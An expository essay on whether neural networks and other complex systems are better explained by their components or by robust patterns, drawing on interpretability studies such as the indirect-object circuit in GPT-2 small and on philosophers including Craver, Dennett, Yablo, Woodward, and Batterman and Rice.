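# Components and robust patterns as explanations of neural networks and other complex systems

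## What components and robust patterns are

People may explain what a complex system does by citing its components or its robust patterns. A component is a part that an investigator can pick out and act on, such as a gear, a nerve cell or one unit of an artificial neural network. A robust pattern is an organisation of many parts that persists while the parts vary. In road traffic, for example, a car is a component, and a traffic jam that persists as cars join and leave it is a robust pattern.

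Cars join a motorway jam at the back and leave it at the front, so all the cars in it are soon replaced, while the jam itself moves backwards. Futility Closet's *Traffic Waves* (2015), a blog post on the work of the physicist Yuki Sugiyama, puts its speed at about 12 miles an hour. Kerner (1996) describes jams on real highways that kept their structure for at least about 50 minutes while crossing a 13.1-kilometre stretch, a speed of roughly 10 miles an hour. Jams can form without an accident or roadworks. Sugiyama's team put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h. Small differences in speed grew until some of the cars stopped, and the stoppage moved backwards round the track. On motorways the same instability sets in at around 40 vehicles per mile.

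Suppose such a jam delays a driver by ten minutes. In one sense the cars fully explain her delay, since she braked because the car ahead braked, and so on up the queue. But the jam also seems a good explanation, because it hardly matters which cars were in it. Other cars at the same density would have delayed her about as long, and removing one would barely have helped, whereas thinning the traffic to below the critical density would have. Explaining why dense traffic is unstable at all, however, requires looking at the drivers and their reaction times.

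The behaviour is whatever needs explaining, which here is the delay. For a language model, it might be completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An explanation by components identifies the parts that produce the behaviour and what each contributes, while one by robust pattern identifies the organisation that keeps the behaviour going when the parts change.

Philosophers of biology have a similar but more exact notion. In *Robustness and Modularity*, Trey Boone defines functional robustness as a system's ability to maintain a function despite substantial variation in the parts and processes that sustain it. He distinguishes this from ordinary stability, which only involves tolerating normal variation, as a petrol engine does when it runs on air-fuel mixtures from about 8:1 to 18:1. Robustness in the sense that interests biologists requires the system to change something in response to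 a disturbance. Under redundancy, a similar part fills in for the failed one, as if an engine had a backup carburettor that came on by itself. Under reorganisation, several different parts change what they do, as if an engine with dead spark plugs turned itself into a diesel. Boone himself is concerned with how such systems affect causal inference.

The traffic jam doesn't meet this definition, because it has no function and the cars that replace one another play the same role in it. It is a robust pattern in the weak sense that it survives the replacement of its cars. Claims about neural networks often require the stronger sense, in which the behaviour survives damage to the parts that normally produce it.

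### Inside a transformer

Much of the evidence from AI concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A neuron is one position in a list of activations, so its activation is a single number.

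Each layer contains attention heads and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between tokens: for each position it computes how much weight to give every earlier position (and itself), and brings in a blend of what is there. The MLP transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

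$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector and h′ₖ is the total in layer k after attention has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

Because the total is a sum, an analyst can ask what any one term contributed to it, which makes the transformer appealing to people who explain systems by their parts. But each term takes the earlier total as its input, so deleting one term changes the terms that come after it.

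A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, so it can be present to different degrees. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per feature, but single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

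A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to separate features that are packed together in another network's activations. It approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where the columns of D are a large learned dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero.

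*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features found in this way with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. A second model wrote a description of each, then used it to predict activations on text held back for the test. The features scored significantly better on average. This is evidence that the features are easier to describe than the neurons. It is weaker evidence that the network computes with them, because automated scores of this kind can be high even on random structure, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

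A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. One much-studied example consists of two attention heads that together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. Calling a subset a circuit seldom implies that no smaller subset would reproduce the behaviour.

### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, researchers can record how probable a model makes "Rome" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in". They then run the same prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with zeros or with its average over many other texts. If "Rome" becomes much less probable, the head mattered for that prediction.

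It may have mattered for any of several reasons. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe, the activations also carry the facts that the prompt is in English and that it states a location, and an ablation can spoil any of this. Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in an activation from another run:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
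2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, and at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. See whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for other places.

The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that track the prompt's language, because the language changes while the landmark stays the same. Patching misses parts that work identically in both runs. For instance, if the two prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, it will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country.

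Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copied its layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they translated the copied state directly into words, the closest match was "France", and "Paris" was only third. What researchers read from an activation can differ from its effect on the output, so they also intervene on activations.

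Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, state the size of such an effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here m is a measure of the output for the input x, such as the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". The activation being tested, z, has the value z₁ in the normal run, and the experimenter sets it to z₂.

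Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour, while patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a part C that depends on parts A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does nothing. If C needs just one of them, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still carries the signal, so A looks irrelevant even though it was working. Trained networks contain backups of this kind, including some that become active only after an ablation (self-repair). A null result from removing one part is therefore weak evidence that the part does nothing.

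### What counts as a component

All of this assumes the experimenter knows what to overwrite. Researchers have proposed quite different units, which Mueller and colleagues compare by how fine-grained they are and how hard they are to find.

| Unit | What it is | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, or its attention or MLP block | The whole output vector | Few to test | Mixes many features and roles |
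| Neuron | One number in the vector | Easy to test one by one | Often polysemantic |
| Group of neurons | Several such numbers | Can capture joint coding | 2ⁿ possible groups for n neurons |
| Attention head | One channel between positions | Few in number, and often with a sophisticated role | Almost always polysemantic |
| Direction | A weighted mix of neurons | Often matches one concept | Infinitely many, and finding one takes extra learned parameters |
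| Subspace | Several directions as one unit | Can hold an abstract variable | Usually needs a hypothesis or labelled data |
| Non-linear feature | A curved shape, such as a circle for the days of the week | Fits what straight directions miss | Little studied |

Mueller and colleagues use "component" mainly for neurons and heads, and acknowledge in a footnote that this is imprecise. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hold that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines. They trace the early focus on single neurons to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, the view that the nerve cell is the basic unit of the nervous system.

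Some researchers still defend the neuron as the unit of analysis. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) tested the neurons of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, and found some that respond selectively to single high-level concepts. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, and it was found in only some neurons of one unusual kind of model. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes yet another unit, the product of a vector for an item and a vector for its role, and warns that an analysis built on the wrong units "will be doomed".

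The meaning of "feature" varies in the same way. Joshi and colleagues count four uses of the word (a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit) and attribute the confusion to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

A network's design specifies its neurons and heads, but an analyst has to compute the mix of neurons that defines a direction. A direction may also involve every neuron in a layer, which makes it look rather like a pattern. It still counts as a component because one can overwrite it as a unit. If it also sustained the behaviour while the underlying neurons varied, it would be a robust pattern too. So size does not separate the two categories, and some disputes over components versus patterns are about which variables to use.

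### The questions in dispute

An account of a network's components and an account of its robust patterns can both be true. People disagree about which is more informative, and the disagreement involves three questions.

Whether to explain a behaviour by components or by a robust pattern depends partly on what stays the same whenever the behaviour occurs. If a network still answers "Rome" after someone disables an attention head, or if a second network gives the same answer using very different heads, then a list of heads describes only one of many cases. The explanation would have to lie in what those cases share. If the same parts are involved every time, there is much less reason to look beyond them.

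Components are also easier to test by intervention, since overwriting one is a routine experiment. Testing a pattern requires varying the parts while preserving their organisation, or breaking the organisation while leaving the parts intact, for example by spacing out the cars in a traffic jam. Even a clean result supports only a limited conclusion. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request after an edit to its activations at one layer. The experiment shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new way of tricking the model.

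The remaining question is which kind of explanation helps people to predict and control the system. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. That standard favours neither kind of explanation in advance. It is also hard to meet. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers can locate a mechanism and confirm its causal role without gaining reliable control of the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

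## The case for explaining by components

The case for components starts from the idea that explaining a behaviour means showing how the system produces it, which philosophers call mechanistic explanation. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, counts this among the dominant accounts of scientific explanation, especially for biology and neuroscience. It gained support as philosophers lost confidence in an older account, which held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the starting conditions. The older account counted some deductions as explanations when they weren't. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The generalisation that opium makes people sleepy only redescribes what happened to someone who took it. Some mechanists make the same objection to explanations that cite only a pattern.

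### Mechanisms and their parts

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do) organised so that they produce regular changes from starting conditions to finishing conditions. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and ion channels, and the activities include releasing, binding and opening. Hochstein points out that swapping the channels with the transmitter molecules would prevent the signal, whereas the molecules of a flowing liquid can change places without altering the flow. Whether the liquid counts as a mechanism is disputed.

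Present-day mechanists don't think of mechanisms as machines. They allow parts that have blurred edges or extend across much of the system, and they accept that a part may behave differently inside the system than it does alone.

*Discovering Complexity* (William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, 1993) describes how scientists look for a system's parts. Decomposition breaks the system's behaviour into simpler sub-functions, and localisation assigns each sub-function to a part that might carry it out. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a researcher might propose that the model recognises the landmark, retrieves its city and outputs the city's name, and then look for the heads or MLPs that do each job. Either step may be wrong. The model might not divide the task that way, or it might do so without using a separate part for each job.

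Craver's test for whether something really is a component, from *Explaining the Brain* (2007), goes by the name of mutual manipulability. Let S be the whole system and ψ its behaviour, and let X be a candidate part and φ what X does. X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
3. some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

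An intervention is ideal if it affects the outcome only through its target. The third condition excludes background conditions, such as a computer's power supply. Cutting the power stops a model from answering "Rome", but asking the model a different question barely changes the power supply.

Researchers use ablation and patching to test whether changing a part of a neural network changes the network's behavior. To test whether changing the task changes the part, they give the model a prompt with a different task and record what the part does. Craver treats effects in both directions as sufficient for relevance and effects in neither direction as sufficient for irrelevance. This leaves open the cases with an effect in only one direction. An attention head with a backup can be one of these cases, since it responds to the task but removing it may not change the network's behavior.

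### From biology to neural networks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook want AI researchers to adopt these strategies. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer approach, in which researchers develop separate explanation methods for separate situations. One such method highlights the parts of an input that most affected a single classification. This can be useful, but it gives little idea of what the system will do with an unfamiliar input. Developers also cannot test every input in advance, because there are too many. Kästner and Crook conclude that people can anticipate a system's behaviour in new contexts only if they know its functional organisation, meaning how its relevant components work together.

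CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, illustrates the case for explaining by components. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it affected the answer, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that responded both to images and to text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. The example supports the claim that knowing the components helps. It gives weaker support to the claim that this knowledge is necessary, because a tester could have found the error by trying the label on a hunch.

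Kästner and Crook's main case, which is more impressive, is a study by Chris Olah's team of a group of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters in five early layers, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into detectors for lines and rough curves, which combine into curve detectors. The team used synthetic images to rule out that the neurons recognised particular curved objects. They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their description, and it responded very much like the original, which it probably wouldn't have done if the description were wrong.

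Kästner and Crook count any robust pattern that underlies or maintains a behaviour as a possible functional component, including a circuit or a representation that involves many neurons. Researchers can therefore look for recurring structures instead of inspecting every parameter, which is Kästner and Crook's answer to the worry that a model with 175 billion parameters is too large to understand. Their argument supports studying the inside of a system over studying only its inputs and outputs, but it doesn't settle how large the units should be.

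Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions that its explanations must meet.

| Condition | What the explanation must do | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Account for the network's own output, such as its next-token probabilities | Explaining a whole product, for example by reading the reasoning a chatbot writes out |
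| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | Idealisations that are only useful rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | Trace the causes from input to output without gaps | Correlations, general laws, and statements of purpose such as "the heart is for pumping blood" |
| Falsifiable | Risk being wrong | Accounts that no experiment could count against |

They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate states it predicts at each layer to closely match the model's activations over a stated range of inputs. A long enough table of questions and answers could be behaviourally faithful but get the mechanism completely wrong.

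None of the four conditions requires the parts to be small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the relevant variables are generally not neurons or individual parameters. They also concede that low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones, and that an explanation of one model may not explain a system of many interacting agents.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) became the standard example of explanation by components. It studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

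The behaviour was completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. To get the right answer, it is enough to find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured Mary's lead, which is the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. The lead averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on this task at about 80%, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

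The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced the signal one head sent to one destination with the signal it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names, and held the other heads' contributions along the way fixed. If Mary's lead fell, the original signal had contributed to it. They used the output as the first destination, then the heads they had just found.

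The destinations were sometimes specific inputs to a head. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position available to it. This comparison determines where the head attends, and the head then copies values from those positions. By patching the queries, keys and values separately, the team could tell whether one head was changing where another attended or what it copied. They sorted 26 heads into seven classes.

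| Class of heads | What they do | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output | Patching their path to the output cut Mary's lead sharply |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Patching the same path raised Mary's lead |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Patching their path to the name movers' queries cut the lead |
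| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first | Patching their path to the S-inhibition heads' values cut the lead |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first | Found by the same patch, and told apart by where they attend |
| Previous token | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" | Patching their path to the induction heads' keys affected the lead |
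| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers are missing | Appeared when the team removed the name movers and searched again |

Patching shows that a head matters without showing what it does, so the team also tested the proposed roles. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the duplicate token heads on sequences of random tokens, and the heads attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token when there was one. This is evidence in Craver's other direction, because changing the input changes what the part does.

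The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from both the name "John" and the place where "John" first appeared, but the place matters more. Nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone. When the team altered the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, Mary's lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

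### How complete the circuit was

Wang and colleagues then checked whether they had found everything. They let the circuit work normally and set every head outside it to its average value over the three-name sentences. Mary's average lead was 0.46 smaller than in the whole model, so the circuit kept 87% of the original lead.

A circuit can do well on this measure and still omit a backup, because either of two interchangeable mechanisms is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The team therefore also required that, for every set K of nodes in the circuit, the gap

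$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. This means that removing the same nodes from the circuit and from the model should do about the same damage. If the circuit fails and the model doesn't, the model has something that the circuit lacks.

The team couldn't test every set K because there were too many. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed one whole class of heads. But when they built K one node at a time, choosing each node to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as badly as the full circuit in this search, although it had done worse on the easier tests. The full circuit was therefore incomplete by the team's own standard. The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't say what those sets had in common.

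It also left out the MLPs, which ran normally throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues explained only how the attention heads route the names, given that the rest of the network works.

They did use the circuit to predict something new. The circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should confuse the model. When they inserted an extra sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one the model had to finish, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This is the kind of prediction Kästner and Crook hope for. But the team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples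 without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand how the model processes them.

### Neurons that respond to many things

An attention head is a fairly large part. Explaining what happens inside an MLP requires something smaller, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. But if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, it has no single job to identify through localisation. Many researchers gave up on neurons for this reason, and critics can take it as a reason to doubt that networks divide into meaningful parts at all.

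One solution is to use sparse autoencoders, which replace the neurons with learned features that are easier to describe. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of its features may need an extra error term that has no interpretation.

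Developers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, which leaves each part with few connections. They then pruned this model and a dense model with similar pretraining loss to the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Removing only these circuits severely impaired the model, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

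*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In the sparse models it tested, a substantial share of the nonzero weights appeared to be individually interpretable, which was not true of the dense models. These results show that a network can have small, readable parts if its developers train it to. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, which are not trained that way. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with linear maps, or "bridges", that convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

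The most direct reply is that ordinary neurons were better units than people thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is", and some sentences had a distracting noun between the two. For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units by estimated importance on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest-ranked units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

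Their score m is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. With every unit outside the circuit C set to its average, they calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average, and each m is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest, in which case a perfect circuit leaves a score of 0. About 200 neurons came close to both. That made the neuron circuits about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

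Earlier comparisons had favoured the features for two reasons. The first was the choice of which values to count as neurons. An MLP computes a long list of intermediate values, applying a non-linear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into the shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had treated the entries of that shorter vector as the neurons. Using the intermediate values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each intermediate value individually, which encourages features to line up with those values, while nothing comparable happens to the entries of the output vector.

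The second reason was how researchers ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by changing its activation in small steps and averaging the effect on the output. This estimate can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the network's non-linear operations fixed at their values for the given input, so it needs one calculation instead of ten. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap. They used it only to rank the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

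The result held when they ranked neurons without using paired sentences. The finding was somewhat weaker on two Gemma 2 models from Google, where the neurons were competitive with the features. The comparison also covers only one grammatical task and particular sets of autoencoders. Its completeness test is easier to pass than the one used by Wang and colleagues, because it removes the whole circuit at once and doesn't search for subsets whose removal could show that the circuit is incomplete.

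In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of Llama to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons by hand from 257 with high importance scores and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing each group changed the model's top answer in five cases out of six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

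A small circuit of neurons can still contain neurons with mixed meanings. One neuron important for verb agreement responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. So the finding shows that explanations in terms of neurons need not be enormous, but individual neurons can still be hard to describe. The number of connections adds to the difficulty, since it took about 100,000 to reach just over 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better methods for grouping them.

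## The case for explaining by robust patterns

Grouping the neurons of a large circuit means deciding which differences between them to ignore. Ignoring those differences makes an explanation shorter, and people who favour robust patterns think it can also make the explanation better. Philosophers have defended that view with separate arguments about what makes a pattern real, how specific a cause should be, and why very different systems behave alike.

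### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers whether beliefs exist. People predict one another very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires, yet neuroscientists may never find anything in the brain that matches an individual belief. He approaches the problem through a simpler case. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white to make five black bars, and adds random noise. The bars are obvious at 1% noise and still visible at 25%, but nobody can see them at 50%.

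To send someone an exact copy, you could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. Or you could describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series will reproduce it.

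Dennett doesn't calculate how many bits the shorter descriptions need, but information theory gives an estimate. Suppose the noise flips each dot independently with probability p. The best code for the exceptions then needs about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Noise | Dots flipped, on average | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
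| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The table leaves out the small number of bits needed to describe the bars. Including them makes the patterned description slightly longer than the full list at 50% noise. At 1% noise, even the crude method of listing each exception's position works well, because each position takes ten bits and the nine exceptions take about 90. At 25% noise, the same method would take 2,250 bits, far more than the full list, so the pattern saves bits only because a better code exists.

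Naming the picture "F" and sending just the name would be cheating, because the name has to belong to a system that can name every possible 900-dot picture. In such a system, the longest names are as long as the full list.

A description often doesn't need to reproduce its subject exactly. "Bars with 25% noise" is very short and fits a huge number of different pictures. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is easy to compress when the aim is to reproduce a whole class of signals rather than a particular one. For example, you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. So an explanation of what many systems have in common may not need to list the details that would count as exceptions when explaining one of them.

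Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and a simple rule determines its next state from the states of its eight neighbours. Some groups of cells form a "glider", which moves diagonally across the grid. The cells never move. Different cells make up the glider over time, much as different cars make up a traffic jam. An observer can predict where the glider will be without calculating every cell, though there is a small risk that debris will destroy it. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such objects. It would need about ten trillion cells, but someone who knew it was playing chess could often predict its next move in their head.

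Philosophers disagree about whether a real pattern needs a matching structure inside the system. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, in the brain. Dennett answers with a second way of making the bars. He scatters black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly picks three vertically adjacent dots and gives all of them the majority colour. This produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step prints ten black dots and then ten white ones. The edges are sometimes a dot out of place, so the two processes can be told apart, but the bars can still be the best short description of both. By the same reasoning, a pattern in a network's behaviour can be real even if no component stores it, so finding the pattern doesn't prove that such a component exists.

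But the criterion allows many patterns. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same data using different patterns. They disagree about which parts are noise, but both make money. He accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

A short description also needn't identify a cause. Barometer readings help to compress a record of the weather, but they don't cause storms. Dennett thinks the patterns he has in mind are causal, and says one can test this by changing things. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts crowd size better than the colour of its lettering does. But this evidence of causation comes from varying the sign, and compression alone can't provide it.

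### How specific a cause should be

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) describes a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but citing "scarlet" as the cause wrongly suggests that crimson would not have worked. Citing "coloured" would be too vague, since the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo says that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect requires and leaving out what it doesn't, so the cause here is the triangle's being red.

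James Woodward developed a related test in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2021), which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let X be the macro variable (whether the triangle is red), Y the micro variable (its exact shade) and E the effect (whether the pigeon pecks). X and Y must each make a difference to E when considered alone, and painting the triangle blue changes both of them and stops the pecking. Y is then irrelevant given X if

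$$P(E \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x), \mathrm{do}(Y=y)) = P(E \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$$

for every value x and every y compatible with it. In other words, once someone has made the triangle red, changing it from scarlet to crimson has no further effect on whether the pigeon pecks. A person who knows only that it is red can predict the pecking as well as someone who knows the exact shade.

Many summaries fail this test. Total cholesterol adds two kinds, one associated with a higher risk of heart disease and the other with a lower risk, so the same total can go with quite different risks. Traffic density does better, at least in that it doesn't matter which cars are in a jam once the density is known. The equation rarely holds exactly outside simple examples, so Woodward also allows it to hold approximately or over a limited range.

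Boone (2019), in *Functional Robustness*, uses similar ideas to rethink multiple realizability, the thesis that different lower-level states can carry the same higher-level state or function. Philosophers used to ask whether humans and octopuses could share a state such as pain, and whether that would stop psychology from reducing to neuroscience. Boone redefines multiple realizability as causal stability at a higher level despite varied causes at a lower one. This can happen within one species or even one animal, for instance when a nerve cell keeps the same electrical behaviour while its ion channels vary. Experimenters can investigate this stability directly, without first settling whether humans and octopuses share a state such as pain.

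Conditional irrelevance has an advantage over compression because it concerns what happens under intervention. A barometer fails the test, since forcing its needle down doesn't bring a storm. The test also shows which changes to the active parts would have made no difference, which a list of those parts leaves out.

The right level of detail depends on the effect being explained, though. If the pigeon pecks harder at brighter reds, "red" explains why it pecked but not how hard. The right level also depends on the alternatives being compared. If a pigeon only sees scarlet and blue cards, "scarlet" and "red" predict its pecking equally well, and we would have to show it other shades of red to tell the two explanations apart.

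The argument also does not always favour patterns over components. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, X could be whether one name mover head attends to "Mary" or "John", and Y the exact weight it gives each name. If the exact weight did not affect the model's answer, the coarser description, X, would be better, but it would still describe a single component.

### Why the details do not matter

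*Minimal Model Explanations* (Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, 2014) centers on the difference between knowing that some details are irrelevant and knowing why they are. Its main example is a toy model of a fluid, in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Real water doesn't work this way, but when many of these particles flow down a simulated pipe, they move fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, with the same curved velocity profile as a real fluid.

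The model shares a few important features with water. In both, interactions are local and conserve momentum, and the model's grid is symmetrical enough not to favour particular directions on a large scale. These features help explain the flow, but Batterman and Rice think a full explanation would also show why they are enough, and why the many differences between water and the model don't affect the flow. Physicists can sometimes show this mathematically, for example by renormalisation, which removes small-scale detail and tracks what remains. Systems for which the same features remain form a universality class. The toy model can stand in for water because both belong to the same class.

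One biological example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter, so parents inclined to have sons will have more grandchildren. That inclination spreads until males are no longer scarce. The argument works whether chromosomes or nest temperature determines an animal's sex. It assumes that sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise, and the predicted ratio changes if they don't.

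Critics can object that the shared features still seem to provide most of the explanation. Being in the same class is also symmetrical, so if it were enough for explanation, water would explain the toy model as well as the toy model explains water. Batterman and Rice are more convincing when they argue that the explanation comes from demonstrating that the differences between the systems don't matter. But that demonstration relies on facts about parts, including how particles collide and what their collisions conserve.

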